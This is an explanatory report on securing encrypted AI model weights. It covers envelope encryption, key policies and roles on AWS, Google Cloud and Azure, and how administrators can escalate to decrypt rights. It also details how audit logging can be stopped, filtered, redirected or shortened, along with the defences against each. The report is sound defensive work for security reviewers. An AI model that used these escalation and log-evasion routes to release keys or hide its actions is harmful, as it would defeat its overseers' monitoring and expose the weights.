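# Key administrators who can both release keys and change audit logging

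## Encrypted weights, their keys and the people who administer them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Companies that train large models often keep the weights encrypted, and a server decrypts them when it loads the model. Whoever controls the decryption keys therefore controls the weights. Some of the administrators who manage these keys may also be able to change the settings of the log that records each use of a key.

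*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want a model's weights in particular. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Rebuilding either model would also require the training data and methods, whereas someone who steals the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND adds that the size of the file makes copying it easier to notice, and that customers need the model online at nearly all times. Servers must therefore be able to obtain the key at any hour.

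### One file and two keys

A company could encrypt the weights with one key and guard that key. The usual practice is to use two. A data key encrypts the weights, and a key-encryption key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. Engineers call this envelope encryption. AWS's *Amazon KMS cryptography essentials*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, expresses it as two operations. With W for the weights, d for the data key and K for the key-encryption key, they are:

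C = Encrypt(d, W)

w = Encrypt(K, d)

The company can store the encrypted weights beside the wrapped data key, because the wrapped data key is useless without the wrapping key. To open the file, a server uses the wrapping key to unwrap the data key, then uses the data key to decrypt the weights.

The extra layer is there mostly for practical reasons. According to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, Google's key service accepts at most 64 KiB of data per call, so a terabyte of weights would take more than fifteen million calls. A data key of the length Google recommends is only 32 bytes, so the server can unwrap it with one call and then decrypt the weights itself. The company can also replace K by wrapping the data key with a new key, without re-encrypting the weights.

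This is convenient, but it makes the weights harder to watch over. A key release is any operation that gives a caller a usable data key or decrypted data, and one key release opens the entire file. A caller who has saved the data key d can decrypt any copy of C without contacting the key service again, even if the company later withdraws the caller's permission or replaces K.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by a security firm and the developer of Claude, gives a reference design for loading the weights. It assumes hardware that isolates one program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system:

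1. The isolated program receives the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from storage.
2. It opens an encrypted channel to the key service and sends the wrapped data key, together with a document signed by the hardware. The document identifies the code that is running and contains a temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the document, unwraps the data key, encrypts it again under the temporary public key and sends it back.
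4. The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

An attested workload is a program that has given the key service this hardware-signed evidence. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the same check for models on NVIDIA's processors, which lets the machine's operator run the service but not read the model. But attestation is optional, and without it the key service returns the data key to any caller with the right permission.

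### HSMs, key services and key policies

The key-encryption key has to exist somewhere in usable form, usually in a hardware security module (HSM). The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines this as a physical device that safeguards keys and performs cryptographic processing. Because the HSM does the decryption itself, the key never has to leave it. AWS states that its top-level keys never leave its HSMs unencrypted, and that the devices are validated at Level 3 under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules.

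A key service puts HSMs behind a network interface and adds access control and logging. The large cloud providers each sell one. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes a service integrated with Google's user permissions and audit logs. Google recommends central key storage partly because it lets a company restrict and audit access in one place.

These measures protect K very well, but a thief can decrypt the weights by using K once, without ever obtaining it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the condition for decrypting changes from "knowing the key" to "having authorization in the KMS API policy" (KMS stands for key management service). Defenders therefore have to guard a list of permissions, which somebody must be able to edit.

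A key policy is the set of rules attached to a key that determine who may use it and who may manage it. AWS's *Default key policy* shows the typical layout. Key users may encrypt and decrypt. Key administrators may change the policy, disable the key or schedule its deletion, but may not decrypt with it. A further statement gives full access to the cloud account that owns the key, and the account's administrators can pass that access on to individual people and programs. If a developer creates a key through the programming interface without supplying a policy, that statement is the entire policy. A company can write stricter rules, such as AWS's published example that lets only an attested workload running the expected code use the key. But AWS also warns that key administrators can give themselves permissions the policy withheld, because they can rewrite it.

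### What a key release leaves in the log

An audit trail is a chronological record of who did what in a system. On Amazon's cloud, a service called CloudTrail keeps this record. AWS documents that by default it covers every operation of the key service, from policy changes to individual decryptions. It logs all successful calls and some failed ones. If the key service denies a caller from another account access to a key, only the caller's account gets an entry, so the key's owner may never learn of the attempt.

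AWS's *Decrypt* prints sample entries for a key release. In one of them, a user named Alice decrypts something at 20:45 UTC on 20 May 2025. The main fields are these:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Identity | The user or role that made the call, its account and the ID of its access key |
| Time and region | The moment of the call, to the second, and the data-centre region |
| Source | The caller's network address and client software |
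| Operation and key | "Decrypt", and the full identifier of the key-encryption key |
| Encryption context | Labels attached at encryption, such as a department and a project |
| Request and event IDs | Identifiers for matching the entry with other logs |
| Read-only flag | Set to "true", since a decryption changes nothing in the key service |

AWS's log entries sensibly omit the ciphertext submitted and the plaintext returned, because a log full of plaintext data keys would be a second place to steal them from. An investigator may therefore have only the labels to work out which file the data key opened. The entry also doesn't show what the caller did next. For attested workloads, AWS's *Monitoring attested requests* describes an additional field with information from the hardware-signed document. If only attested code should ever use a certain key, an entry without that field warrants an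 immediate check.

### Who counts as an administrator

Few organisations have a single job called "key administrator". Several groups hold the powers to release keys and change audit logging, and people in some of these groups would not think of themselves as guarding model weights.

- Key managers edit key policies. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* the corresponding party is the "key-release authority", which also maintains the reference values against which the key service checks attested workloads.
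- HSM officers run the device itself. On the Luna HSM, according to Thales' *HSM Roles*, the security officer initialises the device, sets its global policies, creates and deletes the partition in which cryptographic work takes place, and updates the firmware. Thales gives the audit log to a separate auditor, and no one else can clear it.
- Logging staff control the audit configuration: which events the system records, where the records go and how long they last. They may have no rights over any key.
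- Owners of the cloud account stand above both key managers and logging staff. Every AWS account has a root user, which AWS advises customers to use only in emergencies. Nobody can delete it without closing the account.
- Provider staff operate the cloud underneath. Pattern Labs and Anthropic hold that a provider essentially has access to a key service it hosts, both physically and over the network, and could bypass the customer's policy. The assurance that keys never leave the HSM does not fully answer this, because a dishonest operator would only need the HSM to perform one decryption.
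- Automated agents, such as deployment scripts and AI systems that manage infrastructure, can hold any of these permissions. Whoever controls the program's instructions has its powers too.

Which of these people pose a risk depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but it exposes the key to the customer's account owners and to the provider. A key service that the model's owner builds and runs on its own machine keeps the key from the provider. They say it also eliminates the risk that an intruder edits the policy, which seems overstated, since someone must configure this service too. It is also hard to build, especially the part that checks attestation documents. The third option is to run the key service inside the attested workload's protected memory, so that the key never exists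 outside it. They interpret the top two of RAND's five security levels as requiring this, and note that some current hardware makes it difficult.

### The threat

The attacker controls one administrator, who may be compromised or coerced. An administrator is compromised if an outsider has taken over their credentials or computer, or if they have chosen to betray their employer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list social engineering, a hacked workstation, a leaked access token and recruitment of an insider as common routes to compromise. A coerced administrator acts under threat, order or legal compulsion, and may be harder to spot because the right person is logging in from the usual place at the usual time.

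To read the weights, an attacker needs both the encrypted file and its data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder with an AWS administrator's account could get both. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage, identifies the key that protects them, edits the policy to allow decryption, and decrypts them. Someone may also have copied the encrypted file months earlier and kept it until a key release became possible. Attacks that bypass the keys, such as breaking the cipher, physical tampering or stealing an unencrypted copy left over from training, are a separate matter.

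The attacker also wants nobody to notice. RAND's point about size matters here because an alarm can save part of the file only if it comes before the transfer finishes. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to move across a connection of one gigabit per second, and about thirteen minutes at ten gigabits per second.

A decryption can go unseen in three different ways.

The use of a key may go unrecorded. AWS lets customers exclude key-service events from a trail, because there can be so many of them. The exclusion covers all such events or none, and AWS warns that the trail cannot later recover what it missed. But changing the setting is itself logged, and a company can restrict who may change it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classifies decryption as a data-reading operation, and Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains that customers can configure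 logs of this class and exempt chosen accounts. Cloudaware, a vendor of cloud-management software, states that these logs are off by default because of their size, while logs of administrative changes are always on. If so, a customer who kept the defaults would have a record of the policy edit but not of the decryption.

An administrator who can both release keys and change audit logging could destroy or alter the record of a release. NIST warns of this risk in a control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, which says that people with privileged access who are themselves being audited may inhibit the auditing or modify its records. The control lets only a defined subset of privileged users manage the logging. Keeping a copy of the log that the administrator cannot alter or delete also protects the record.

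Even if the audit log remains complete and accurate, nobody may read it in time. The entry for a theft can look very much like the entry for a server loading the model routinely. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. They propose this to reduce unexpected decryption attempts, but it would also reduce the number of routine entries that could be confused with a theft.

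### Two powers in one pair of hands

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures, advises separating duties so that the people who administer access control do not also administer audit functions. NVIDIA's design for encrypted models makes one party, the key-release authority, responsible for both the release policy and the audit of releases. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the things the design does not protect against. The authority could divide these duties among its staff, but it would have to do so through its own procedures.

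A review of any such system should therefore check whether any one administrator can both bring about a key release and stop, alter or delete the record of it. An administrator with both powers can take the weights and hide the fact. Ensuring that nobody holds both powers helps, but if nobody reads the log, the power to decrypt is enough to take the weights unnoticed.

Who can both release keys and change audit logging also depends on whether we count permissions that administrators could obtain by using the ones they already hold. An administrator's reachable permissions include both kinds. For example, a key administrator on AWS may have no right to decrypt anything on the day of an inspection but be able to gain that right with one policy edit.

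## How a key administrator can gain the power to decrypt

An administrator who lacks permission to decrypt may still be able to grant it. A person has the permission if the key service would accept a decryption request from them now. They can grant it if they can change the rules so that the service accepts such a request from someone, possibly themselves. Similarly, a hotel receptionist may carry no room key but still be able to program a card for any room.

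### The default AWS key policy, statement by statement

When someone creates an ordinary encryption key in Amazon's web console, AWS gives it a policy with four statements:

| Statement | Whom it covers | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Account access | The AWS account that owns the key | Every operation, for anyone to whom the account's administrators pass it on |
| Key administrators | The users and roles chosen as administrators | Changing the policy, creating grants, managing tags and aliases, enabling, disabling, rotating and scheduling deletion |
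| Key users | The users, roles and outside accounts chosen as users | Encrypting, decrypting, re-encrypting and generating data keys |
| Use through AWS services | The same key users | Creating, listing and revoking grants, but only through another AWS service |

The account statement identifies the account by a string ending in "root", but according to AWS's *Examining the key policy* this does not mean the root user. The statement lets the account's administrators grant permission for any operation on the key through identity and access management (IAM) policies, which are rules attached to users and roles rather than to the key. It does not itself give any individual permission. Anyone who can write IAM policies in the account can therefore grant permission to decrypt, even if neither they nor the recipient appears in the key policy. Without the statement, IAM policies that allow use of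 the key have no effect, although policies that deny it still work.

The root user's power over the key also comes from the account statement. AWS's *Key policies in Amazon KMS* states that nobody, including the root user and the key's creator, has any permission on a key unless a key policy, an IAM policy or a grant allows it. A company can therefore give the root user no access to the key, though this has a drawback described below.

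Key administrators lack the decrypt permission but can edit the key policy to add themselves to the key users. They can also create a grant, a separate record that lets one identity perform listed operations with one key. AWS explains that someone whose permission to create grants comes from a policy can use them to allow any operation that grants support, including decryption, without having permission to perform it themselves. The recipient can belong to another organisation. A grant doesn't change the key policy, so a reviewer has to check the key service's list of grants as well as the policy.

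AWS already has a safer form of the power to create grants. AWS's *Creating grants* explains that a person who receives this power through a grant can pass on only the operations in that grant, under conditions at least as strict. The default policy statement for key administrators gives them the power without those limits. Policy edits and new grants are both logged, but the log entries help only if the administrator cannot interfere with the log.

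The administrators' statement also allows every operation whose name begins with certain words, such as "Create", "Put" or "Update". If Amazon adds an operation with such a name, existing administrators automatically get permission to use it. A company can prevent this by listing the permitted operations one by one.

A less obvious way for an administrator to gain the power to decrypt is through tags and aliases. A tag is a label on a key, an alias is an alternative name for it, and IAM policies can refer to either. One of AWS's example policies allows decryption with every key tagged "Purpose=Test". If a company used that policy, an administrator could add the tag to the key that protects the model weights, and within about five minutes everyone covered by the policy could decrypt with that key. The administrator could do so only if the policy covered an identity they can use. AWS warns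 that administrators who can neither edit policies nor create grants may still control access this way. Companies can defend against this by restricting who may manage the tags and aliases that their policies depend on.

Key users can decrypt but cannot change the list of users. However, the fourth statement lets them pass some access to other Amazon services, for example so that a virtual machine can use an encrypted disk. By default, this permission covers every connected service that uses grants, but a company can limit it to the services it needs.

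### Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, a role is a list of permissions assigned to a person or program. The table compares the main built-in roles with AWS's default. It covers two Azure products, Key Vault and Managed HSM, and Managed HSM has its own set of roles.

| Role | May already decrypt | Can assign decryption, including to its holder |
|---|---|---|
| AWS key administrator | No | Yes |
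| Google Cloud KMS Admin | Only through other Google services | Yes |
| Key Vault Contributor, older access policies | No | Yes |
| Key Vault Contributor, role-based access | No | No |
| Key Vault Crypto Officer, role-based access | Yes | No |
| Key Vault Data Access Administrator | No | Yes |
| Managed HSM Administrator | No | Yes |
| Managed HSM Crypto Officer | No | Yes |
| Managed HSM Crypto User | Yes | No |

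Google Cloud's *Permissions and roles* recommends the Cloud KMS Admin role for broad administrative access without the ability to encrypt or decrypt. But the role includes permission to set a key's access rules, so its holder can assign themselves a role that allows decryption. It also includes permission to decrypt "via delegation", meaning through other Google Cloud services, so the administrator has some ability to decrypt even before changing any access rules.

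Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* states that only holders of the Owner or Cloud KMS Admin role can grant or revoke access to keys. The full list is probably longer, because a role assigned on a project, a folder or the whole organisation applies to every key beneath it. Anyone who can assign roles at those levels can therefore also grant the power to decrypt.

Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* describes a deny policy that prevents key managers from decrypting. An administrator who then assigns themselves the decrypting role still cannot decrypt, unless they can also edit the deny policy. Google also sells a monitoring tool that reports anyone who has both administrative and cryptographic permissions on the same key. The tool can catch a self-assignment after the fact, but because it checks permissions already held, it does not report an administrator who could assign themselves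 decryption but has not yet done so.

In the older of Azure Key Vault's two access control systems, each vault has its own access policies. Microsoft warns that anyone with the Contributor role, or any other role that can change the vault's settings, can add themselves to these policies. Datadog Security Labs' *Escalating privileges to read secrets with Azure Key Vault access policies* describes how the security company reported this to Microsoft. Microsoft replied that it "is not a vulnerability", since contributors can manage access policies, but clarified its documentation. The system does work as designed, but a customer who had read only that the Key Vault Contributor role gives no access to keys could easily have assigned it too freely.

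The newer system, role-based access control, takes this power away from contributors. Microsoft's warning lists only two roles that can then manage permissions, Owner and User Access Administrator. Microsoft's *Provide access to Key Vault keys, certificates, and secrets* adds a third, Key Vault Data Access Administrator, which can assign only certain roles. Some of those roles allow decryption, so the restriction does not prevent holders from assigning themselves one. Contributors cannot switch a vault back to the older system, because that requires permission to assign roles.

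Microsoft made role-based access the default for vaults created with API version 2026-02-01 or later. Existing vaults keep the access system they had, so a company with older vaults needs to check which system each one uses.

The Crypto Officer role has different powers in Key Vault and Managed HSM. In Key Vault, a Crypto Officer can perform any action on keys but cannot manage permissions. In Managed HSM, according to Microsoft's *Local RBAC built-in roles for Managed HSM*, a Crypto Officer can manage roles but cannot decrypt. The Managed HSM officer can, however, export keys and assign the Crypto User role, which allows decryption. The Managed HSM Administrator cannot manage keys but can also assign that role.

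### New roles

An administrator may be able to gain the power to decrypt without changing the key policy or assigning any of the provider's standard roles. On AWS, a role is an identity that authorised people and programs can take on. If the account statement is in place, someone who can create a role, attach permissions to it and take it on can give that role the right to decrypt. Because this leaves the key policy unchanged, AWS tells customers to examine all IAM policies in every account that the key policy names.

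Removing the account statement closes this route, but an administrator may still be able to decrypt by taking on the model server's role. The key policy names that role, while other settings determine who may take it on. An administrator who can change those settings can take on the role, and the key service will then treat them as the model server. A company therefore has to protect the roles named in a key policy as carefully as the policy itself.

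Google Cloud and Managed HSM let customers define their own roles. Microsoft's *az keyvault role definition* shows a custom role whose name and individual operations the customer chooses. A reviewer who searches for the standard decrypting roles by name could miss a custom role that allows decryption. A new role normally has no effect until someone assigns it, but an administrator who can add decryption to a role they already hold needs no new assignment. Permission to write role definitions therefore deserves the same scrutiny as permission to assign roles, and in Managed HSM both are part of role management.

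### Calculating reachable permissions

An administrator may also combine these routes, obtaining one permission and using it to obtain another. A reviewer who looks only one step ahead would miss permissions gained this way, but can find them by repeating the calculation until it adds no new ones.

Let P₀ be the set of permissions that a person holds at the start. For any set P, let G(P) be the permissions that someone holding P could confer on themselves, or on an identity they can use. Then calculate:

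Pᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ ∪ G(Pᵢ)

Each round adds any permissions that the person's current permissions make it possible to obtain, and the process stops when a round adds nothing. The final set, P*, contains every permission the person can reach. It is a fixed point because applying the rule again leaves it unchanged. If the configuration contains n permissions, at most n rounds can add anything. The person can gain the power to decrypt with a key K if and only if "decrypt with K" is in P*.

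Suppose that a company protects its weights with key K and sets up three roles:

| Role | Holds at the start | First round adds |
|---|---|---|
| Key manager | Edit K's policy, disable K | Decrypt with K |
| Model server | Decrypt with K | Nothing |
| Log manager | Change the audit configuration | Nothing |

As assigned, no role has a permission that belongs to another, but the key manager can gain the ability to decrypt in one step. Being able to decrypt does not help the key manager obtain any other permission, so a second step adds nothing, and the key manager still cannot change the audit configuration.

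Now suppose the log manager also creates roles for the rest of the company and attaches permissions to them, and K has the default account statement. In the first round, the log manager then also gains the power to decrypt. The log manager can now both release the key and change the logging, although the company never assigned them any permission on K. If the key manager removes the account statement, the log manager can no longer gain that power this way, as long as they cannot also change who may take on the other two roles.

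### Why the general problem has no solution

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that it can be very hard to determine whether someone can gain a particular right. The paper represents an access system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A command first checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed list of steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object.

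This model can represent a policy edit as a command that adds "decrypt" to the administrator's cell for key K if the administrator has the "edit policy" right over K. Harrison and colleagues asked whether, starting from a given table, any sequence of commands could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. If none could, they called the starting table safe for that right.

They proved that this question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Their proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It was already known that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to make an access system imitate any Turing machine:

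1. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and a chain of ownership rights puts the subjects in order.
2. The rights that a subject has over itself record the symbol in its cell. One further right marks where the machine is reading and what state it is in.
3. For every move of the machine, a command deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. When the machine reaches the end of the tape so far, the command creates another subject.
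4. The right that stands for the final state enters the table only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can always tell whether a given right will appear in an access system, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem for Turing machines, which is impossible. Harrison and colleagues added that the question can be undecidable even for a single, suitably built system.

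The result does not rule out checking a particular system, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out. An algorithm can check any system in which every command performs only one step. The policy edit above is a one-step command, but a command that both creates a role and gives it permissions takes more than one step. Harrison and colleagues considered their one-step systems too restricted to be realistic. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on computer security, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size.

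The undecidability proof also requires an unlimited supply of new subjects. A real cloud configuration is finite, and Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that finite resources make safety decidable. They warn that deciding it may still be impractical, because the general problem probably takes exponential time even without commands that create anything.

The calculation of reachable permissions does not need an exhaustive search because it only adds permissions. In the 1976 model, a command may delete one right while entering another, so an exhaustive search has to consider a huge number of combinations. The simpler calculation assumes that a person keeps every permission they obtain, so it may report a power that the person could not actually get because one step would remove a permission they need for the next. It will not overlook a power, provided that G includes every way of conferring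 permissions, but this is hard to ensure in practice because a reviewer can easily forget grants or tags.

A deny rule counts as in force until the administrator can remove it. One hypothetical new role, with every permission the administrator could attach, can represent all the roles they might create.

Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before the test, because a trusted owner who could give a right away would otherwise make every system look unsafe. The administrator has to stay in the table here, because the reviewer is testing whether the administrator could gain the power to decrypt. The reviewer should instead assume that no one else helps the administrator.

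### The risk of lockout

Administrators have a good reason to hold these powers, because a company cannot correct a mistake in a key's policy if nobody can change the policy. In AWS's example, a policy gives only one user access to a key. If the company deletes that user, nobody can manage the key, and the company has to ask AWS Support to restore access. The account statement reduces this risk because it covers the root user, which cannot be deleted. A company that permanently loses the key protecting its model weights also loses every copy of the weights that depends on that key.

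This is a strong argument for letting somebody recover the key, but a weak one for giving that power to everyone who looks after it. AWS does not require the account statement, and several narrower policies are possible:

- Everyday administrators can do without policy edits and grants. AWS's *RBAC for Amazon KMS* advises customers to assign only the permissions that administrators need, which may be fewer than in its own example. Disabling or rotating a key requires neither power.
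- If administrators do need to create grants, the company can attach conditions. AWS's *Controlling access to grants* (2025) explains that both key policies and IAM policies can carry them. The default policy already uses such a condition to restrict key users to grants for Amazon's own services.
- The account statement can list management operations instead of all operations, so that IAM policies can no longer confer decryption directly. If the list includes policy edits, however, decryption returns in the second round of the calculation. The account's administrators first obtain the right to edit the policy, then use it to obtain decryption.
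- An IAM policy can deny decryption to everyone in the account except the model server. A key administrator cannot remove this rule by editing the key policy. The rule does not bind identities in other accounts, so the company must also prevent grants to outsiders.

Under any of these policies, someone can still gain the power to decrypt, because whoever can repair a broken key policy can also add themselves to it. A company can give the power to repair key policies to a separate recovery role that nobody uses day to day, and require several people to approve each use.

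The review should also include the cloud provider's support desk. *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* (Wittig, 2024) describes how AWS Support's recovery process could give a locked key to another administrator of the same account, and recommends restricting who may change the account's contact details.

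## How an administrator can weaken the audit record

An administrator who obtains the power to decrypt and then uses it normally leaves two entries in the audit log, one for the change that conferred the power and one for the decryption. Hiding the theft means dealing with both. An administrator can try to do this in five ways:

1. Stop the record, so that the system writes no more entries.
2. Filter it, so that the system leaves out certain events and keeps the rest.
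3. Redirect it to a place where the company's defenders don't look.
4. Shorten its retention, so that the system deletes entries before anyone reads them.
5. Disable something it depends on, such as the storage that receives the log or the key that encrypts it.

On AWS, CloudTrail delivers its record through trails, which are standing instructions from the customer to copy events into a storage bucket. The table shows which AWS permission each of the five powers requires and what trace its use leaves.

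| Power | Change on AWS | Permission | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halt or delete the trail | `cloudtrail:StopLogging` or `cloudtrail:DeleteTrail` | An entry for the change, then no new files |
| Filtering | Change which events the trail includes | `cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors` | An entry with the new filter, then fewer events |
| Redirecting | Point the trail at another bucket | `cloudtrail:UpdateTrail` | An entry naming the new bucket, then nothing new in the old one |
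| Shortening retention | Add a rule to the bucket that deletes files early | `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` | An entry for the rule, then missing older files |
| Disabling a dependency | Disable the log's key, or shut CloudTrail out of the key or the bucket | `kms:DisableKey`, `kms:PutKeyPolicy` or `s3:PutBucketPolicy` | An entry for the change, then failed deliveries |

The last two powers need no CloudTrail permission, so a company that checks only who can edit its trails will overlook the people who manage its storage and keys.

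Missing entries can be as good a warning as the entry that records the logging change. Servers that load a model have to decrypt its data key, so a defender who knows roughly how often this happens can set an alert for when decryptions stop appearing in the log. This alert would catch an administrator who stopped or redirected the log, but not one who filtered out a single identity or deleted entries a day after they arrived.

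### What a trail can leave out

Excluding key-service events from a trail filters out key-policy edits and new grants as well as decryptions. The trail therefore omits both the entry where an administrator gave themselves the power to decrypt and the entry where they used it. AWS advises anyone who finds no key-service events in a trail to look for the entry that records the settings change.

A milder change, setting the trail to log only write events, also removes decryptions from the record. AWS's *Logging management events* explains that a trail can collect read events, write events or both. Read events change nothing in the account, and AWS counts decryption as one. Encrypting, decrypting and generating data keys typically make up more than 99% of a customer's key-service events, while operations such as disabling or deleting a key make up less than 0.5%. AWS describes write-only logging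 as a way to keep the relevant events and drop the high-volume ones, which can save a lot of money for a customer with several trails. That makes sense for a company mainly worried that someone might delete its keys, but a company protecting model weights needs the high-volume events because the theft would appear among them. If it had followed this advice, its trail would already exclude decryptions, and an attacker would not need to change the settings.

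Neither setting affects Event history, a separate record that AWS keeps for every account. It holds the last 90 days of management events in each region, and customers cannot edit it. AWS states that customers cannot exclude key-service events from it and that a trail's filters do not apply to it. Decryption with a key in the key service is a management event, so Event history records it regardless of these settings.

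The event then appears only in Event history, where someone would have to search for it within 90 days. That search may well not happen, because many companies build their alerts on the files that a trail delivers, and those alerts would miss the event.

Customers can also collect events in event data stores, which are searchable archives with finer filters that can exclude particular operations or the actions of a particular identity. Excluding all key-service events leaves a conspicuous gap, but if an administrator excludes only their own identity, the servers' routine decryptions still appear and the total number of events hardly changes. Any filter that names a person or a role should therefore have a written reason and approval from someone other than that person.

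Shortened retention is hard to notice for a similar reason, since the newest entries look normal. CraftedSignal (2024), a service that publishes detection advice, recommends an alert for any new rule that deletes a bucket's files in under three days. That threshold seems too low, because a four-day rule would not trigger the alert and few companies review their decryptions within four days. Changes to a log bucket's retention should be rare enough that a company can set an alert for every one.

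### A log that depends on a key

By default, Amazon encrypts a trail's files with keys that it manages. AWS's *Encrypting CloudTrail log files, digest files, and event data stores* explains how to use a key from the customer's own key service instead. Reading the log then requires permission for both the bucket and the key, so people with access only to the storage can't read it.

The drawback is that the log now depends on that key. AWS states that CloudTrail cannot deliver the logs if someone disables the key or if the key's policy no longer lets CloudTrail use it. The same applies to event data stores. Under AWS's default policy, key administrators can disable the key and change its policy, so the administrator of the log's key can interrupt a trail without any logging permission.

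Many companies have one team that manages all their keys. Under the default policies, any member of that team could give themselves permission to decrypt the model weights and could also disable the key the log depends on. The company may believe it has separated key management from logging, because no one on the team is listed as able to change the trails.

An administrator can also make existing log files unreadable, temporarily by disabling the key that encrypts them or permanently by deleting it. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, so an alert on the deletion request leaves time to cancel it. The request also appears in Event history, which does not depend on the customer's key.

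The best defence is to give the log its own key, with administrators who have no rights over the key for the weights. A company can also stay with Amazon's own encryption, which none of the company's administrators can disable, but reading the log then no longer requires a second permission.

### Defaults on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud says its Data Access logs, which include decryption, are off by default for all services except some parts of BigQuery, its data-analysis product. Customers cannot turn off Admin Activity logs, which cover configuration changes, including changes to a key's access rules. Looking up those rules counts as data access, so an administrator who views them without changing them leaves no log entry under the default settings.

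On Google Cloud, the settings for Data Access logs are part of the access policy of a project, a folder or the whole organisation. Changing them requires permission to set that policy, which also lets an administrator assign roles, including roles that allow decryption. A single permission can therefore be enough both to release a key and to switch off the record of its use. Someone who can set access rules only for a single key cannot change the log settings.

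An organisation can limit the damage by turning the logs on for the whole organisation. Settings from different levels add up, so a project administrator cannot turn off a log that the organisation has turned on. Exemptions also add up, however, so a project administrator can add to the list of accounts that Google Cloud leaves out of these logs. If administrators exempted their own accounts, their decryptions would stop appearing in the log while everyone else's still appeared. The change leaves an entry in the Admin Activity log, and Google offers an organisation-wide constraint that blocks new exemptions. A company that keeps the keys to its model weights on Google Cloud should turn on this constraint.

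On Azure, a diagnostic setting determines whether and where a vault's events are sent. Audit logging for Key Vault is off by default, according to a security benchmark reproduced by Cloudaware and an older version of it in Tenable's *5.1.5 Ensure that logging for Azure KeyVault is 'Enabled'*. Microsoft likewise instructs customers to enable logging for Managed HSM by creating a diagnostic setting. Managed HSM has only one category of log events, so the setting covers all of them or none. Azure also has a built-in policy that checks for vaults without logging.

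Anyone with permission to write diagnostic settings can stop, filter or redirect the log. Azure's general Contributor role includes this permission. In vaults that use the older access policies, contributors can also give themselves permission to decrypt. Under role-based access, they can't do that, but they still control the log.

The table compares the three clouds.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure Key Vault |
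|---|---|---|---|
| Default record of decryptions | Event history, for 90 days; longer only with a trail or an event data store | None | None |
| Default record of changes to access | Event history, for 90 days | Admin Activity log, for 400 days | Activity log, for 90 days |
| Permission that can turn off the record of decryptions | Changing the trail or its filter | Setting the access policy of the project, folder or organisation | Writing diagnostic settings |
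| Narrowest exclusion | One identity, in an event data store | One identity | One category of events |
| Record that customers cannot turn off | Event history, with decryptions | Admin Activity log, without decryptions | Activity log, without decryptions |

AWS has the safest default because it records a thief's actions without any setup by the customer, whereas on the other two clouds the customer has to act before there is any record to check. But AWS keeps this default record for only 90 days, so a customer who never created a trail or an event data store has nothing older.

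### Organisation-wide trails, log accounts and retention locks

A company can protect its audit record by keeping it where the administrators of the weights have no permissions. On AWS this takes several measures, because no single one covers all five powers.

AWS customers can group their accounts into an organisation, headed by a management account, and create one organisation-wide trail for all of them. Administrators of the other accounts can see this trail but cannot change it, so they cannot stop, filter or redirect it. They might still be able to remove their own account from the organisation, which would end the trail's coverage of that account, so the company also has to forbid this with an organisation-wide rule.

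The trail should deliver its files to a separate account used only for logs, so that administrators of the account that holds the weights cannot change how long the files are kept. The key that encrypts the logs should also be in the log account. This adds little work, because a customer can use one key for the logs of many accounts.

Keeping the key for the weights in a different account from its callers also helps, because AWS then logs successful decryptions in both accounts. An administrator who controlled the logging in one account would still leave an entry in the other.

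A retention lock guards against early deletion. Amazon's storage service offers two modes. In governance mode, people with a special permission can override the lock. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete a locked file or shorten its retention period, and a rule that deletes files early has no effect on it. Google Cloud and Azure storage have similar locks that customers cannot shorten.

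A lock protects only the log files that arrive, so it does not help if an administrator has filtered the trail. If someone deletes the log's key, the lock preserves files that nobody can read. CloudTrail can also deliver digest files, which contain a signed fingerprint of every log file from the past hour. A defender can compare these with the log to see whether anyone has altered or removed a file.

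These measures still do not constrain a few people. Administrators of the management account can change the organisation-wide trail for every account at once. They can also close the log account, and Amazon deletes the contents of a closed account after about 90 days, even if they are locked. Amazon's staff operate the systems that write and store the record. A company can keep the number of management account administrators very small and require more than one of them to approve a change. Its main protection against Amazon is a second copy of the log stored elsewhere, although that copy is still made from the record Amazon produces.

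### Nickolas Sharp

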